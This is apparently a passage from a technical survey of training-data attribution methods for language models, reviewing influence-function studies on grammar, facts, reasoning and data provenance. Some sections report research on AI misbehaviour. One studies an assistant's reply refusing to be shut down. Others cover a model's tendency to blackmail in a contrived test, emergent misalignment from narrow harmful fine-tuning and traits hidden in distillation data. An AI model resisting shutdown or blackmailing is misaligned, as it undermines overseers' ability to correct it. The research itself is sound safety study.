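Sindlinger and colleagues describe two such results. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on facts it did not already know, written in fixed templates. The text-search formula BM25 found the relevant statements better than TracIn or embedding search did. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrackStar and found that it was also worse than BM25 at finding text that supports a fact.

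One reply is that the text that states a fact may not be the text that taught it to the model. A sentence saying that Warsaw is the capital of Poland shares its main words with the query, so BM25 is almost certain to rank it highly. But if the model learned the fact from thousands of other sentences, this one contributed very little. The model may also have learned it indirectly, for instance from texts that mention Warsaw far more often than any other Polish city. On this view, a method scores well on the benchmark by finding relevant text, whereas influence functions estimate how training text affects the model's predictions.

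Sindlinger and colleagues cite research that partly supports this reply. Christoph and colleagues (2025) observed that models recalled some facts even though the two names involved never appeared together in any training text the researchers could match. They attribute this to the model's general tendency to favour certain answers and to transfer from related facts. But Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) and Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that removing or anonymising mentions of the people and places involved suppresses the learning of facts.

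The reply is weaker against the 2022 result, because mT5 did not know the facts before fine-tuning and so most likely learned them from the planted statements. The reply is more plausible for pretraining, where a model may see the same fact in many forms, but it still needs evidence that the texts an influence method selects affect the model more than those BM25 selects.

### Retraining without a grammatical rule or a fact

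Sindlinger and colleagues designed their November 2026 evaluation to avoid assuming which text taught the model. They trained GPT-2-type language models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and tested each property in three steps:

1. Separate the training sentences that have the property, such as a grammatical construction, from those that do not.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
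3. Rank a sample of about five million training sentences by their influence on these queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

They chose four grammatical phenomena that seemed likely to depend on specific sentences. Each query is a pair of sentences, and the model gets it right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability:

- existential "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars";
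- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself";
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore";
- *wh*-islands, a restriction on the form of questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?".

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark with 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model had to choose the right answer from an average of about 32 candidates, for each of three wordings of the same fact. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that contained both names, and every sentence that contained just one of them if that name was not very common. Their main text collection supported only 601 of the facts, so they trained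 another model on 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia, which supported 3,221.

To separate the property from everything else in the query, they ranked training sentences by a contrast score:

$$\Delta\mathcal I(z)=\mathcal I(z,s^+)-\mathcal I(z,s^-)$$

Here $s^+$ is the correct sentence, $s^-$ is the incorrect one, and a positive influence score means that $z$ helps. A training sentence about boys getting hurt would raise the probability of both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", so most of its effect cancels out. A sentence that links "boy" with "himself" should keep a high score.

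The table gives the results for the largest models. The accuracies are percentages of all queries, and the precision is for the best influence method on the queries that the filtered model no longer answered correctly.

| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Precision in the top ten | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | Up to 86% | Worse |
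| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | Up to 51% | Worse |
| *Wh*-islands | 58.7 | 44.5 | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30% | Better (100%) |
| Facts, main collection | 18.8 | 15.1 | Up to 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | Up to 26% | Worse |

The best result, 86% for existential "there", comes from a small part of the test. The filtered model still got 91.3% of the 1,000 pairs right, so at most 87 pairs could depend on the removed sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some relevant sentences. For reflexives and negative polarity items, the filtered model's accuracy fell to about chance (50%), so the removed sentences clearly mattered, yet the influence methods put fewer of them in the top ten.

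BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive pronoun, so the contrast amounts to a search for "himself". With facts, removing the shared words hurts BM25. When the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the contrast removes "Paris", and any sentence about France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did much better at finding facts when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone, so its poor result on facts here does not overturn the earlier results.

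The contrast score also requires a matching wrong answer, which a user explaining an ordinary output usually won't have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for existential "there", *wh*-islands and facts. It did not work well for reflexives and negative polarity items, so the precision in the table overstates what a user could expect without a contrast.

The results for facts support the idea that models can learn a fact from text that does not state it. The full Wikipedia model answered about 660 of the supported facts correctly. After the sentences that contained both names were filtered out, only 261 of these answers were lost, so about 60% remained. Some of the remaining correct answers may be due to alternative names that the filter missed or to lucky guesses on the multiple-choice test. Filtering also corrected some answers. For example, with "Warsaw"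 gone from the training text, "Prague" could become the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

### What the other top-ranked sentences contain

An attribution method can be right to select a sentence that lacks the target property. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top ten sentences that K-FAC selected, and most of those that lacked the full grammatical phenomenon contained part of it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For negative polarity items, the partial matches included sentences with only a negation or only an item such as "anymore".

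They also checked whether the sentences that did have the phenomenon used the same words as the query. For negative polarity items, about 30% of these sentences used a different item, so a query with "at all" might retrieve sentences with "ever". Only 11.3% used different words for existential "there", and fewer than 3% on average for reflexives and *wh*-islands. The rankings for the last two therefore reflect specific words much more than a general rule.

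For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues find this reasonable to some extent, because sentences with one name are far more common and can teach the model which answers are likely in general. In the precision figures for facts, a sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both names, although the researchers had deleted many sentences with only one name from the filtered model's training data. Some of the "misses" were therefore part of the data whose removal made the model forget the fact.

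About 22% of the sentences in the top ten were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to normalisation, which divided each gradient by its norm. Suppose that mentioning Buenos Aires adds 1 to a sentence's gradient in the direction that matters for the query, and that the other words add an orthogonal component of norm 3 in a long sentence and 0.5 in a short one. Without normalisation, both sentences score 1. With it, the long sentence scores $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ and the short one scores $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.89$. Normalisation therefore removes the bias towards large gradients but favours short texts that contain little besides the right name.

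Among the influence methods, K-FAC was the most consistent. It had the highest precision on all four grammatical phenomena and was close to TrackStar, the best method on facts. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest, which agrees with the theory that curvature matters. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed and did not tune the methods' settings, so small differences between K-FAC and TrackStar may not be reliable. They tested only GPT-2 architectures, with parameter counts on the order of a hundred million. They expect larger models to draw more on abstract connections, in which case fewer of the influential sentences might share the query's exact property.

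### Removing the indirect evidence

If sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" help a model learn reflexives, removing enough of them should make the model worse at reflexives. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this on 15 grammatical phenomena. They call a sentence direct evidence if it contains the phenomenon, as judged by hand-written rules, and indirect evidence if it doesn't but still helps a model learn the phenomenon.

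They trained five language models with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by their effect on the model's preference for grammatical sentences. Their scores were relative, like those of Barshan and colleagues. They discarded the direct evidence, then retrained the model from scratch without the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the data. They tested the retrained model on sentence pairs they had not used for the ranking.

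For every phenomenon and all five models, removing the sentences selected by influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing those selected by influence scores, so the sentences with the most words in common with the queries were not the ones that mattered most for learning. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the reply about fact tracing, although it concerns grammar rather than facts.

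Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3, so the influence scores did not simply identify sentences that are useful for learning English in general. The selected sentences met at least some of the structural conditions in the rules for direct evidence at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences, but their vocabulary was only 15% to 33% more similar to that of the queries.

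Removing indirect evidence even lowered accuracy more than removing direct evidence in the five phenomena with enough direct evidence for a comparison. But Dai and colleagues picked the direct evidence at random and the indirect evidence from the top of a ranking. The comparison therefore does not show that indirect evidence is more useful in general, and the 60,000 most influential sentences containing the phenomenon might have mattered more. Some of the largest losses were also in phenomena that the original models had hardly learned, including one with an accuracy of 31%, below the 50% expected by chance.

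These results look much better for influence functions than those of Luo and colleagues, who also deleted 2.5% of the training data but saw only small, unstable changes in how often models declined to answer. One difference is that Luo and colleagues deleted fine-tuning examples, and their models may already have learned to decline during pretraining. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so no earlier training on other data could make up for what they removed.

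Both grammar studies use rules to identify the relevant sentences, but relevant text is harder to identify this way for abilities that a model builds from several parts. *MathaMAGICal* describes a test of such an ability. The training text combines filtered educational web pages with four kinds of planted arithmetic: worked examples, basic facts, verbal procedures and traces of computer code. The planted text covers single operations and multiplication followed by addition, but the test problems require addition followed by multiplication, as in (7 + 45) × 3 = 156. Because no planted text has this form, there is no direct evidence to find, and the researchers have to check MAGIC's scores by removing subsets of the data and retraining.

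### Replacing the query with a concept

The studies so far explain a model's answers to particular queries. A developer may instead want to know which data made a model malicious or flattering, but much of any single response has nothing to do with the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answers a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, but also mentions identity verification and privacy. The researchers grouped the influential training data by topic and found that ordinary influence functions pointed to topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

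Concept Influence replaces the query's loss with a measure of the trait inside the model. The user chooses a layer and a direction $v$ in its embedding space that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates embeddings with the concept from those without it. If $a(q,\theta)$ is the query's embedding at that layer, the strength of the concept is $f_v(q,\theta)=v^\top a(q,\theta)$. The score of a training example, written with the same sign as the ordinary influence formula, is

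$$-\nabla f_v(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept in the model's processing of the query. For the question about revenge, the highest-scoring topics included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. These seem more relevant, but they come from one query. Only retraining can show whether the method finds the data that matter.

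Kowal and colleagues planted harmful data in four fine-tuning datasets. The harmful half of each dataset contained bad medical advice, malicious opinions, insecure code or mistakes in maths problems, and the other half was normal. Training on such narrow data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, and ranked the training examples. They then retrained on different parts of the ranking and had another language model rate how evil or flattering the retrained models were.

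Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while the selected examples produced scores about ten times as high. The retraining also showed that some harmful examples had a much stronger effect than others, a difference that the labels "harmful" and "normal" do not capture.

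Kowal and colleagues also derive two cheaper methods from Concept Influence by dropping parts of the formula. Without the Hessian and the effects of the parameters on the embeddings, what remains is roughly how far training on an example would push the embedding along $v$. Projection difference estimates this by comparing the embedding of the training answer with that of the answer the model would have given itself:

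$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the training answer and $y'$ is the model's own answer. The vector filter also drops $y'$ and uses only $v^\top a(x,y)$, which measures how strongly the training text expresses the concept. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

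The methods that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the behaviour in question, as with malicious opinions and the trait "evil". They did much worse on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. This is to be expected, since a wrong sum does not look evil even if training on many wrong sums makes a model behave badly. Gradient-based methods can detect such an effect even when it is not apparent from the text.

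On ordinary data, the methods that need less compute may be enough. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned another model on OASST1, a public collection of conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter performed best overall. With only the safest 5% of the data, the model reached the same score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The experiment shows that the filter is useful for choosing data. It provides little evidence about attribution, because the differences in the evil score are small on a scale of 100 and nobody knows exactly which conversations caused the increase.

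### Traits that the training text does not show

Searching the training data for text that displays a trait won't find the responsible examples if none of them display it. This can happen in distillation, where developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, in which researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a student on the remaining sequences. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher.

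The effect, called subliminal learning, typically occurs when teacher and student share the same underlying model. It is a difficult test for attribution because the researchers know the source of the trait but not which examples carry it. If each number sequence contributes a tiny amount, an accurate list of the ten most influential could still explain almost none of the trait. BM25, which matches words, cannot connect a list of numbers with owls. Influence functions might, because they compare gradients, but the sum over many weak examples would matter more than any single score.

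Developers face a similar problem in practice. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini picked up during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. The traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For both traits, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the responses with responses from a different teacher model removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not.

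A leave-one-out test would therefore have suggested that these prompts were unimportant, even if it removed the whole group at once. Perhaps the remaining responses from the old teacher were enough to pass on the trait, while the new teacher's responses trained the model to behave differently. Luo and colleagues likewise found that rewriting answers changed a model's behaviour far more than deleting them. Engels and Nanda still do not know which data points, or which features of them, cause traits to survive filtering.

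Controlled datasets may make this easier to study. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) uses pairs of datasets in which one teacher has a planted trait and the other does not. It reports that GradDiff, an unsupervised method, can identify the planted trait. This would help a developer who suspects that a teacher has passed on a trait but does not know which one. To decide which responses to replace, the developer would also need to know where in the data the trait is. A test of that has to measure whether the trait disappears after retraining, because nobody can recognise the responsible responses by reading them.

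## Case studies of trained models where the true source is unknown

Most people who use an attribution method do not know in advance which training data produced the behaviour they are studying. They read the highest-ranked training examples, look for something the examples have in common, and conclude that the model learned the behaviour from it.

Suppose the ten most influential scans for the misread envelope all have a short top bar, and one clerk labelled all ten. The short bars may have caused the mistake, or they may just be common in that clerk's batch. The post office could run two checks, though few case studies include both. It could lengthen the bars in those scans and retrain the network. It should also count the short bars among the other 190 scans, since a feature that most scans share would show up in almost any list of ten.

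### A dog that helps to identify a fish

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3 with only its final layer retrained, the same network they used in their data-editing attack. The other was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels. They chose a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly and computed the influence of every training image on each classifier's prediction for it.

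For the support vector machine, a training image's influence fell as its pixel distance from the test image grew, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance. Images of either animal could help or harm, and some of the most helpful were dogs.

In the two-pixel example, $x_q^\top H^{-1}x$ was negative, so a training image with the same label as the query was harmful. Here the value is computed from embeddings, and a negative value makes a dog helpful because its label is the opposite of the fish's. The helpful dogs were images that the network represented very differently from the test fish.

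Koh and Liang also looked at the two most helpful images for each classifier and concluded that Inception had learned the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched images superficially. The second conclusion is safe, because a Gaussian kernel on pixels is nearly zero for distant images. The first is an interpretation of two photographs for one test image. Clownfish photographs can share an orange colour, white stripes and a coral background, and influence scores do not distinguish the effects of these features. Editing the colour or background of the helpful images would have been one way to test which features mattered.

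### Word overlap in language inference

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, used influence rankings to look for a suspected artefact in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). An artefact is a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data without the understanding the task is supposed to require. Other researchers had suspected that models answer yes whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words.

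Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs and tested it on 30 pairs from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For one pair, the model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most helpful training examples included the sentence "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". None of the four helpful examples they print turns a passive sentence into an active one, but the premise and hypothesis share words in all four. The model may therefore have reached the right answer by counting shared words.

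To go beyond single lists, they fitted a curve to all the training examples for each query:

$$\text{word overlap}\approx a\,I^2+b\,I+c$$

Here $I$ is the influence score. The coefficient $a$ is positive if the examples at both ends of the ranking have more overlap than those in the middle. It averaged about 0.0033 for the HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs, so overlap was much less prominent among the influential examples for the ordinary pairs.

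They also edited the queries. In HANS pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis, they inserted a negation into the hypothesis, which reverses the correct answer. The coefficient for word overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. A reader who had only noticed a coincidental pattern would not have predicted this change.

The coefficient for overlap was almost the same whether the model answered that the premise implies the hypothesis (0.00328) or that it does not (0.00330). Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the overlap in both cases. But then the overlap cannot explain why the model gave one answer and not the other. All the HANS queries have complete overlap, so training pairs with a lot of overlap may be influential simply because they resemble the queries.

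For each query, Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence on the prediction and retrained the model with five random seeds. The model's confidence fell by 11.6% on average, whereas removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%. In sentiment analysis, where the model classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the falls were 6.0% and 1.7%. The highest-ranked examples therefore mattered to the predictions as a group.

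However, the removals do not test the role of word overlap, because the removed examples have other things in common. The four most helpful examples printed all have the same label as the prediction. If that holds for most of the 1,000 removed examples, the new training set has fewer examples of that class, which alone could lower the model's confidence. Removing random examples with the same label would have been a better control. Han and colleagues describe finding an artefact in the top examples as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

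### The first use on large language models

Grosse and colleagues studied whether language models repeat passages from their training text or generalise from it, without looking for a specific artefact. Their models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Some queries were simple sentences, such as one that names the first US president. Others were replies from an AI assistant, including one in which it refused to consent to being shut down.

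The four models had only been pretrained, and all were smaller than the model behind the assistant. The results therefore concern how a model could learn a reply during pretraining, but do not explain why the finished assistant gave it.

The researchers used EK-FAC and searched mostly unfiltered text. They used their text-search filter only to check for copying, where shared words are what a reader should look for.

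#### How widely influence is spread

Most training sequences had scores near zero, and the highest scores followed a power law. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. This share was spread across 100,000 of the ten million sequences.

The size of the scores also supports the conclusion by Grosse and colleagues that the model learned these replies from many examples together. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted for this analysis had a sequence above 1. If the effects added up, it would take 500 sequences with a score of 0.1 to raise a reply's log-probability by 50.

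They also checked whether their method would detect copying. For six queries containing famous passages, the top sequences always included the exact passage. They found no clear copying in the assistant's other replies, which is good evidence against word-for-word repetition.

The same check shows why small scores alone would not have been enough. The top sequence for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* contains the exact sentence but scores only 0.009, because the line appears in many places and adding one more copy changes little. Influence spread over thousands of sequences can therefore mean that the model combined many different texts or that it saw the same text many times, and only the content of the sequences distinguishes these cases.

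#### From shared words to shared themes

The most influential sequences for the smallest model tended to share short phrases with the query. For the largest model they were often related by theme:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to be shut down | Political and church history containing words such as "continue" and "existing" | A novel in which the computer Hal talks with the crew before ignition; a man close to death in a desert |
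| A word problem about selling hair clips | A lawsuit about the clips on a lift cable | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
| A comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | Text about the band Nickelback | Political satire |
| A search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Code that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

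The difference was small for simple facts, such as the usual measure of inflation. The top 100 sequences often contained the necessary information at every model size.

A test with translations gives further evidence of the shift towards themes. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the influence scores. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Translation removes nearly all shared wording, so something else must connect the sequences with the queries in the larger models.

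This check compares influence scores with other influence scores. The researchers validated EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model because retraining large language models would have been too expensive. They also used a coarser approximation of the curvature for the largest model, so a small part of the difference between model sizes could come from the method.

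#### Word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the influential sequences for the query about the first president mentioned the office before the name "George Washington". They tested this pattern with sentences they wrote themselves, using the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", a fact the model could not have learned before.

Sentences that gave the office first and the name second had high influence scores even when the wording changed. Putting the name first lowered the score considerably. Deleting the office from such a reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed a similar effect. In one example, a training sequence of English sentences with Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing each pair lowered the score to 0.030, close to the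 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the model starts processing its input in its lower layers but predicts the next words in its upper layers. If so, an update that improves the prediction of "Zorald Pfaff" would not improve what the model does after that name appears in its input.

This is their best-supported observation, because they changed one feature at a time. However, the result concerns estimated influence near the final parameters. They point out that a full training run might connect the two orders through non-linear effects that influence functions miss.

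#### Imitation or planning

The reply about shutdown raises the question of whether the model was planning to preserve itself. For the largest model, the influential sequences were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person, often with some desire to survive. For two other queries, in which the assistant talked about acquiring resources, the influential sequences were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating such texts at an abstract level.

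They rightly call this weak evidence against planning. If a model had learned to plan from a great many examples, each would have a tiny score and none would appear at the top. A list of the highest scores is therefore more likely to reveal imitation than planning, whichever one produced the reply.

#### Which sequences the reader sees

The selection of printed examples also favours readable explanations. Some top-ranked sequences seemed irrelevant, and these often had almost all of their influence in a few tokens. The researchers marked a sequence as spurious if

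$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t|a_t|}>\frac23$$

where $a_t$ is the influence of token $t$. If the influence is split equally between two tokens, the ratio is 0.71 and the sequence is left out. With three tokens it is 0.58 and the sequence stays in. Grosse and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the excluded sequences are errors of the algorithm or real influences. If they are real, the filter removes evidence that the model responds to isolated words.

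Even after filtering, the printed sequence is not always the highest-ranked one. According to the captions, the search algorithm in the table ranked third and the calculation about friends ranked second, and the researchers skipped five sequences of repeated words to reach the lawsuit. The examples in the main text are illustrations rather than a random sample, though the researchers print longer lists in the appendix.

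They also hired crowdworkers to summarise the top sequences for seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but they saw only influential ones, and people asked to explain a connection can often find one. Mixing in random sequences would have shown how often that happens.

### Procedural knowledge

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared factual questions with reasoning questions, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They argue that models reason with procedural knowledge learned from text that demonstrates how to solve a type of problem.

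If a model answers a question by retrieving a fact, documents that state that fact should rank highly in influence, so the top documents should differ from fact to fact. If it applies a procedure, the same demonstrations should rank highly for many questions, and they need not contain the answer to any of them.

In an online comment, Kellogg (2025) reads the paper as showing that language models learn procedures and do more than autocomplete. A ranking cannot establish that much, because worked solutions share notation, vocabulary and layout as well as a procedure, and any of these could make one document influential for a whole class of questions. If the search covers only part of the training text, failing to find an answer near the top of the list is also weak evidence. A stronger test would remove the demonstrations from the training text, keep other text with the same notation, retrain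 the model, and check whether it still solves the problems.

### A map of the training data

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3-7B, a language model whose developer, the non-profit institute Ai2, published its training data. As Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains, researchers have to be able to confirm that the model trained on the documents they score. Matlin and colleagues gave up on reading single documents because they considered the scores too noisy.

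The researchers sorted documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 categories. They sampled up to 10,000 documents per category, 5.68 million in total, scored them with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each category. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the error of their average is a hundredth as large as that of a single score, but averaging does not remove an error shared by a whole category.

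They did this for four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two are parts of MMLU that test knowledge of social sciences and of science and technology (STEM). Matlin and colleagues report that the 576 averages for the last three benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, while SocialIQA's averages correlated with the others at only 0.06 to 0.22. Text about literature and social life helped with SocialIQA, and technical documentation was the most helpful format for the other three.

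The researchers conclude that social reasoning draws on different parts of the training data. However, SocialIQA asks about ordinary life in ordinary language, whereas the other three benchmarks consist of exam questions, so the difference might reflect the style of the questions more than the kind of ability they test.

The most extreme category was literature in the format of customer support. Its average was 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA, but 7.3 below it for social-science knowledge and 5.8 below it for STEM knowledge. Its documents average 245 words, while the whole sample averages about 1,850 tokens. Length may partly explain these extreme values, since Sindlinger and colleagues found that dividing gradients by their norm favours short texts.

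A category can also have a high average influence and still contribute little to the model. The largest category in the full training data is more than 100,000 times as big as the smallest, but the researchers sampled about the same number of documents from each category. A category with a tenth of another's average influence but 1,000 times as many documents would contribute 100 times as much in total.

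#### What unlearning confirms

To check the results, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it does worse on chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they had the model unlearn either the documents with the most influence on a benchmark or random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three random seeds and compared the loss of accuracy:

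| Benchmark | Median extra loss from unlearning influential documents (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores identified documents that mattered for SocialIQA, but there is little or no evidence that they did so for the two knowledge benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the ones the scores identified. This weakens the comparison between benchmarks, because three of its four profiles lack clear causal support. A later version of the paper adds two other open models. Unlearning also had a selective effect in both, but different categories mattered, so the map applies to one model and its data, not to language models in general.

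The test is also narrower than the map. It compares influential documents with random ones from the same topic, so it does not show that literature matters more for SocialIQA than, for example, science does. Unlearning documents also differs from never having trained on them. It uses their gradients to adjust the finished model in the opposite direction from training, which is close to the small local change that an influence score predicts. A model trained without those documents might have learned the same ability from others.

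### Findings that recur

Several of these studies found that individual documents or sequences matter little. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over very many sequences, and Matlin and colleagues needed thousands of documents per category to get a stable result. Dai and Gifford measured the effect of leaving data out when training image generators, and their results are consistent with this. A top-ranked document is therefore best treated as one member of a large group, even when it seems to fit the query perfectly.

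Influence also shifts from superficial to more abstract resemblance in more than one study. Pixel distance explained the influences in Koh and Liang's support vector machine but not in Inception, and shared words explained those in Grosse and colleagues' smallest model better than those in the largest. Only the second comparison varies size within one family of models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues' retraining experiments on grammar give some causal support for abstract influence, because the influential sentences shared little extra vocabulary with the queries. Those models were very small, though, so abstract influence does not require a large model.

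The evidence on facts and reasoning is less consistent. Ruis and colleagues treat them as different, and Grosse and colleagues found that influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and in the middle layers for mathematics and programming. But in OLMo3-7B, much the same categories helped with science reasoning and factual knowledge. Posing the same reasoning problems both as exam questions and in everyday language would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of style.

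## Whether the selected examples stay the same when conditions change

Suppose the post office scans the difficult envelope a second time. The new scan differs from the first only by a little noise, and the network again gives "7" a probability of 0.48. The mislabelled 7 was the most influential training image for the first scan, but three other images are the most influential for the second. Since the network makes the same error even though the top examples have changed, those examples can't be the reason for it in any simple sense.

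The network may compute the same output in different ways for the two scans, or the calculation that selects the examples may be unreliable. To find out which, researchers change one condition at a time and check whether the selected examples stay the same.

### A slightly different input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed only the image being explained. They retrained the final layer of Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, and the model classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. For each of 200 test images, they then computed a barely visible change, at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, that lowered the influence of the three top-ranked training images without changing the predicted flower.

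On average, only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five, and the scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the network became more confident in correctly identifying a sunflower, yet the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. Random noise of about the same size had much less effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.8 between the old and new scores.

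Ghorbani and colleagues explain the difference by the number of inputs. In the influence formula, $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ does not involve the query, so any change in the scores must come from the query's gradient. For a simple model with output $g(w^\top x)$, a small change $\delta$ in the input alters this gradient by a relative amount of about

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta$$

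Suppose each of $d$ inputs changes by $\varepsilon$, and the weights are equal in size with squares that add up to 1. If all the changes move $w^\top x$ in the same direction, the total change $w^\top\delta$ is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. That is $16\varepsilon$ for a scan of 256 pixels and about $518\varepsilon$ for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Random changes mostly cancel, so the total is typically $\varepsilon$, however many inputs there are.

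This argument explains how the scores can change a lot, but not how their order can change. In the simple model, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so all the influence scores do too, and their order stays the same. Inception has many non-linear layers below the one that Ghorbani and colleagues retrained. The ranking depends on the embedding these layers produce for the query, so the small change in the pixels must have moved the embedding in a direction that affected the ranking but not the label.

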